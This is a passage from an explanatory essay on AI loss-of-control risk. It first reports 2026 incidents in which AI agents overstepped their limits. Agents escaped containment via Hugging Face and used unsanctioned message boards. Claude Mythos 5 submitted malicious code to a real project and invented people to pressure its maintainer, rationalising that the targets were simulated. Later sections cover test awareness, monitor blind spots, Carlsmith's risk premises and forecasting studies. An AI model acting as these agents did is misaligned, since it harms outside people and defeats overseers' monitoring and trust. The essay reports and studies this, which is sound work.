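Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, but the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems lasted longer. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and a Washington Post article excerpted in the AI Incident Database says that OpenAI staff did not notice for weeks.

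The investigators had six days on site and more material than they could read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned fixes would work. METR considers both questions part of a full inquiry, according to The Decoder.

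### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that its model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

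AISI points out that no model broke out of its test environment. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The incident is therefore weak evidence that an AI could escape a sealed system, but much stronger evidence that one would try something its operators had never authorized. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, but the model also went out of bounds in runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

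Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether this was an honest mistake. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue. With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet even with 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

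Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model gave many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated and, as far as they could find, no clearly bad ones that the maintainer was real. A model that was only confused should make some errors in both directions. They suspect that training favoured finishing the task, though they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect.

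This result is a problem for supervising an AI by reading its reasoning, because a monitor that sees the model conclude that its target is fictional may let the action pass. The result also suggests that asking a model what it would do is unreliable, since six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people.

### Fewer violations and more suspicion

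Later Claude models did much better in simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each of which began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Such summaries had contributed to the real incident.

They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
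|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rates for OpenAI's models rose with each release, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already warned in September. Because the rates fell at one company and rose at another, these figures show no general trend towards safer behaviour.

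Test awareness makes both trends hard to interpret, because it can bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid in real life, so the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high as a guide to real behaviour, though the attacks were still outside its instructions. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may instead behave better than usual, which makes the test understate the danger. The later Claude models voiced this suspicion far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs.

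A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model has exactly Mythos 5's habits, but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test of its conduct. If it suspects one in a share *a* of the scenarios, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × 60%

The measured rate would fall to 1%, the figure for Opus 5, if the model suspected a test in about 98% of scenarios. If it suspected a test in only half of them, the rate would still be 30%. So suspicion alone could explain the whole fall only if the newer models suspected a test nearly every time. Few models would switch so cleanly between two kinds of behaviour, but suspicion could still account for part of the fall.

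Looking only at scenarios in which the model voices no suspicion may not solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Mythos 5 almost never mentioned that it might be in a test while working, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the fall in Anthropic's rates to better alignment.

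### Warning sign or ordinary failure?

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that people had lumped together several different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. In all of these cases, he said, nobody was monitoring the tests properly, a problem any competent security team knows how to fix.

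Considerable evidence supports this reading. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert, and has since tightened internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring. A careful maintainer was enough to defeat the most serious attack. Serious cases also seem rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. In most of those transcripts, though, the model probably had no chance to do such harm, so the search provides little evidence of how often a model would do so given the chance.

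People who see these incidents as a warning sign can answer that monitoring would have caught the behaviour but not removed the models' willingness to engage in it. Nobody told these models to deceive anyone, and some carried on despite clear evidence that they should stop. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which a more capable agent might overcome. The human mistakes were also ordinary ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a government safety institute each left a dangerous test without proper monitoring in the same year. Even if such mistakes are fixable, people may not reliably fix them in time.

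Both sides cite the fact that people detected and stopped the incidents, but the record includes only incidents that somebody detected. Undetected ones would be missing whether or not control was working. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August, after the company's first search had missed it.

The two readings could also both be true, because July's failures could be easy to fix even if a superintelligence would be impossible to control. A fair comparison therefore needs two complete hypotheses. The first is that people could not control a superhuman AI built with today's methods. The second is that they could, and that the July incidents were ordinary engineering failures. The table below shows what the likelihood ratios might be, meaning how many times more probable each observation is under the first hypothesis than under the second. The probabilities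 are invented, and each one takes the rows above it as given.

| Observation | If superhuman AI is uncontrollable | If it is controllable and the failures were ordinary | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents go far out of bounds in badly monitored tests | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| People stop them before a catastrophe | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One company's later models break the rules much less in tests | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

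Present systems are weak enough that people can stop them whichever hypothesis is true, so the second ratio is close to 1. The third would be lower if the later models had not recognised so many tests. The product of the three ratios is about 1.07. This would raise Ann's probability that a superintelligence would escape from 80% to 81%, and Ben's from 20% to 21%.

The dispute is mostly about the 0.60. If someone who expected AI to be controllable would have given the July incidents only a 30% chance beforehand, the first ratio doubles to 3, and Ann ends at about 90% and Ben at about 35%. AISI, which tests such agents, admits that it did not anticipate behaviour this extensive and severe, though it is easy to say in hindsight that unmonitored agents were bound to misbehave. It had seen no clear need to tell models with alignment training to leave strangers alone. Using the lower figure is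 therefore the more honest choice for anyone who shared AISI's expectations, while a security engineer who had predicted trouble can keep the higher one.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

A failure of containment is better evidence about more capable AIs than a success is. If an AI gets past a set of safeguards, a more capable AI that wanted to could presumably get past them too, but safeguards that hold against one AI might still fail against a more capable one. Evidence from a failure is less useful once people replace the safeguards, so the break-in at Hugging Face is weak evidence about a laboratory that has since rebuilt its test environment.

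A model's willingness to attempt a delivery can fall or rise sharply in its successors. In the table of attempted deliveries, the rate fell from 60% for one model to 0.3% for a successor from the same company, and rose from 0% to 32% in two releases from another company. Nobody could have predicted either change from the earlier model alone.

When the risk from a model is low because its abilities are limited, the risk can rise even if the model's inclinations stay the same. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of making a serious attempt to escape control, and an attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The risk of escape is 0.01%. If the system's successor is just as likely to try but would succeed half the time, the risk is 5%, which is 500 times as high.

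The simulated challenges show the same problem on a smaller scale. When GPT-6 Astra and the later Claude models held back from an attack, their reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that stops only when it gets stuck will stop less often as it becomes more capable.

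AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That is the right aim, and achieving it would make models' willingness to cause harm matter less. But engineers can test an environment only against the attackers available today, the strongest of which are current models and security experts.

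## Forecasts and structured debates between people who disagree

No one can test who would win a contest between people and a superintelligence, so that part of the dispute rests on judgement. Researchers have looked for ways to make these judgements explicit enough to examine and, where possible, check.

### Six premises multiplied

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith split the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, about the same premises.

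| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Versions that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
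| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, and the superforecasters' figures give 0.2%. The last premise is about how bad the outcome would be. Someone who only wants to know whether people would keep control can stop after the fifth, which gives 5.4% and 0.5%.

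The estimates for the separate premises are more useful than the totals. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build such systems and find them hard to make safe. They were more optimistic only about the later stages, in which the systems would have to do enormous damage and then defeat everyone who tried to stop them. More evidence that alignment is difficult would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

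Carlsmith's reasons can also be checked. He left a 35% chance that the fourth premise was false, partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and people to respond to them. He gave the third premise only a 40% chance of being true, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the systems deceived their testers. That expectation seems somewhat less likely to hold now that models often recognise tests.

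He called his overall estimate highly unstable. When he tried low and high guesses for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers of his argument were even further apart. Thorstad, who disputes the step from useful power to catastrophic power-seeking, estimated 0.00002%, and Soares estimated more than 77%. Multiplying the probabilities can't show which estimate is right, because the result only combines each person's opinions about the premises.

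### Can a long chain hide a risk?

Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes a conclusion look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. If the right probability for each of six premises is 90%, but someone who dislikes sounding certain gives each 75%, the product falls from 53% to 18%.

When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may also forget to assume that the earlier ones are true. The fifth premise applies in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage that people failed to prevent, and disempowerment could be much more likely in that world than it seems now. A list of premises can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith mentions that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and he would add a percentage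 point or two for cases outside his chain.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their answers. A group's average answers need not multiply to its average overall estimate, so the gap doesn't prove a bias, but it suggests that estimates depend on how the question is asked.

Carlsmith replied to the objection in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He argued that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true. As a check, he reworked the argument with three premises instead of six and got 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, again about 5%. He admitted the check was weak, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

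The forecaster Eli Lifland raises a different objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The chain lists the steps needed for catastrophe, but it could instead list the steps needed to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If lasting safety requires five successes, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of reaching safety is only 33%. The choice of chain therefore affects whether survival looks like the default or like an achievement. It seems worth working through both, because if the two answers conflict, some of the numbers are wrong, though the conflict doesn't show which ones.

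### Two months with the other side

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate and useful, tried to find out whether people would still disagree about AI risk after hearing each other out, which a table of probabilities doesn't show. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

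Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were concerned that it might. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

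The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The arguments had even less effect than these small changes suggest. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they would presumably have noticed without the project.

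The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of how much experts in general disagree. The gap's persistence through two months of paid, moderated discussion is more informative. Other adversarial collaborations have often ended without a decisive result too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

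### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which here meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, tried to summarise that person's views and suggested possible cruxes. The project generated about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that participants spent about ten minutes each on, and developed four that took participants about an hour each.

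A good crux is a question that has a real chance of going either way and whose answer would change a participant's forecast. In one worked example, a participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts must average to her current one (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%).

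The value of the crux is how much its answer should improve her forecast on average:

value = 0.35 × D(0.28, 0.20) + 0.65 × D(0.157, 0.20)

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the new forecast q equals the old forecast p, and grows as they move apart. With logarithms to base 10, this crux is worth 0.0045. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% as much as the oracle. The median concerned participant's best crux was worth about 5% as much as an oracle, and the median sceptic's almost 10%.

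Another score measures whether learning the answer to a question would bring two people's forecasts closer together. In principle, one answer could remove nearly all of their disagreement. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, but both think catastrophe is very likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree mainly about whether that growth will happen, so they would nearly agree by 2030, when they would know the answer.

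None of the participants' questions came close to that. The best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. Someone at 0.1% also can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later being at 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A small expected change therefore doesn't show that a sceptic is closed-minded.

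The sceptics mostly wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities rather than theory. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly that kind of evidence, although it didn't test whether AI could keep itself running against its owners' wishes.

The two groups' other leading cruxes hardly overlapped. The concerned group expected to learn a lot from whether respected alignment researchers changed their minds, and from whether major powers went to war. The sceptics expected to learn the most from whether superforecasters changed their minds. Cruxes about other people's opinions don't much help an outsider identify which fact about AI would settle the matter, though it may be reasonable to follow peers who are responding to new evidence. The median person in both groups expected to learn nothing from whether AI sped up economic growth, a popular topic in public debate.

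### What kept the two groups apart

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side put them. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement, at least as measured by the questions about 2030.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would come afterwards. The question most closely related to human control was when AI would displace people as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

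The median forecasts were 40% and 30% for a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. Part of the agreement comes from counting more kinds of disaster, but much of the original dispute seems to have been about timing. A sceptic's forecast of 0.12% by 2100 is therefore weak evidence that they think people can control a superintelligence, since they may just not expect to face one soon.

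Rosenberg and colleagues also point to differences in outlook that go beyond AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study suggested a simpler explanation for the difference over theory: people who predict a break with the past can't rely on precedent, so they have to offer a theory. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. He thought that if such an argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough.

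That inference depends on whether their skill at prediction extends to AI. (The study's journal version, which appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, has "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its title.)

### Marking the forecasts of 2022

An earlier tournament offers a partial check on that skill. Between June and October 2022, the institute had 169 superforecasters and subject specialists make predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

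| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

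Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from the four results gives about 65 in favour of the specialists' expectations, but the real figure must be a good deal lower because the results aren't independent. One general improvement in language models lies behind all four. The results are also evidence about how fast AI advances, and the specialists could be right about that but wrong about whether people can control the resulting systems.

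The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but the specialists made bigger mistakes about green technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

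The institute then compared people's accuracy on these questions with their views about the risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. So neither optimists nor pessimists can claim that the better forecasters are on their side. Nobody can know whether good short-run forecasters are also better at long-run forecasting until the long-run results are in, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts. Most research on forecasting skill covers events no more than two years away, and predictions about 2100 lack the quick feedback that makes expert intuition reliable.

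More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

Even a correctly recorded forecast is easy to misread. After criticism from titotal and others, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected how *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a later panel of AI experts, described a 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030. On average, the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% probability. Someone nearly certain that progress would be slow could give the same answer if they expected their colleagues to be split.

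### Mapping arguments by machine

A forecast also leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on nearly eight years of Lex Fridman's podcast, up to March 2026. Two models separately listed each guest's conclusions about the risks of AI and the premises behind them, and a third reconciled their lists. Of the 1,943 conclusions they extracted, 76% relied on at least one premise that the guest had left unstated. The models also labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

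The method can set two people's arguments side by side even if they have never debated. Yann LeCun concludes that people can manage catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures. One of his arguments is that an AI that tries to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He also argues that countermeasures have followed breakthroughs throughout history, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

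Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and compares a permanently safe machine to a perpetual motion machine. Besides his premises about bugs and the lack of a second chance, he argues that AI systems will keep modifying themselves, that verification is never completely certain, and that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code elsewhere.

Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. The models found seven points of conflict and traced them to three roots:

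- Will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (a forecast)
- Could a world with many good AIs recover from a catastrophic failure? (a causal claim)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to failures that nobody can recover from? (labelled a current fact, though it could equally be a forecast)

The study doesn't judge whether either argument is sound, but laying them out like this makes the weak points easier to see. LeCun's spam filter protects people only if they can trust an assistant as capable as the attacker. If the attacker is a superintelligence, this assumes much of what is in dispute. Yampolskiy compares lasting control to perpetual motion, but known physical laws rule out perpetual motion, and no known law rules out lasting control. Their conclusions also conflict less than they seem to, because it could be impossible to guarantee safety forever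 even if the risk stays low enough to manage.

Koçak and colleagues ran the same comparison on 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They judged 82% of the pairs to be in real conflict, and then looked for the roots:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
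| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what will happen and what causes what. Koçak and colleagues say that the two sides "rarely divide over current facts", which is a little strong, since facts account for almost a fifth of the roots of disagreement. That is still about half the share one would expect from how often guests mention facts. Values matter even less here, but they matter more in the podcast's discussions of AI companions, where guests disagree about whether a relationship with a machine can be good.

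These percentages describe the reasons guests gave on one podcast, which may differ from the reasons they hold their views. The method also pairs guests who spoke years apart. The optimists' most common argument was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, but a guest who said so in 2018 was considering very different AI systems from those a pessimist saw in 2026. Some of the disagreements might disappear if both guests spoke today.

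Koçak and colleagues hope that evidence and research can narrow disputes over forecasts and causes. The participants in the 2023 collaboration had a similar dispute, and the answer to their best single question would close only about a twentieth of the gap between them by 2030. Several surprising answers together might change their minds much more, but the organisers didn't ask about that.
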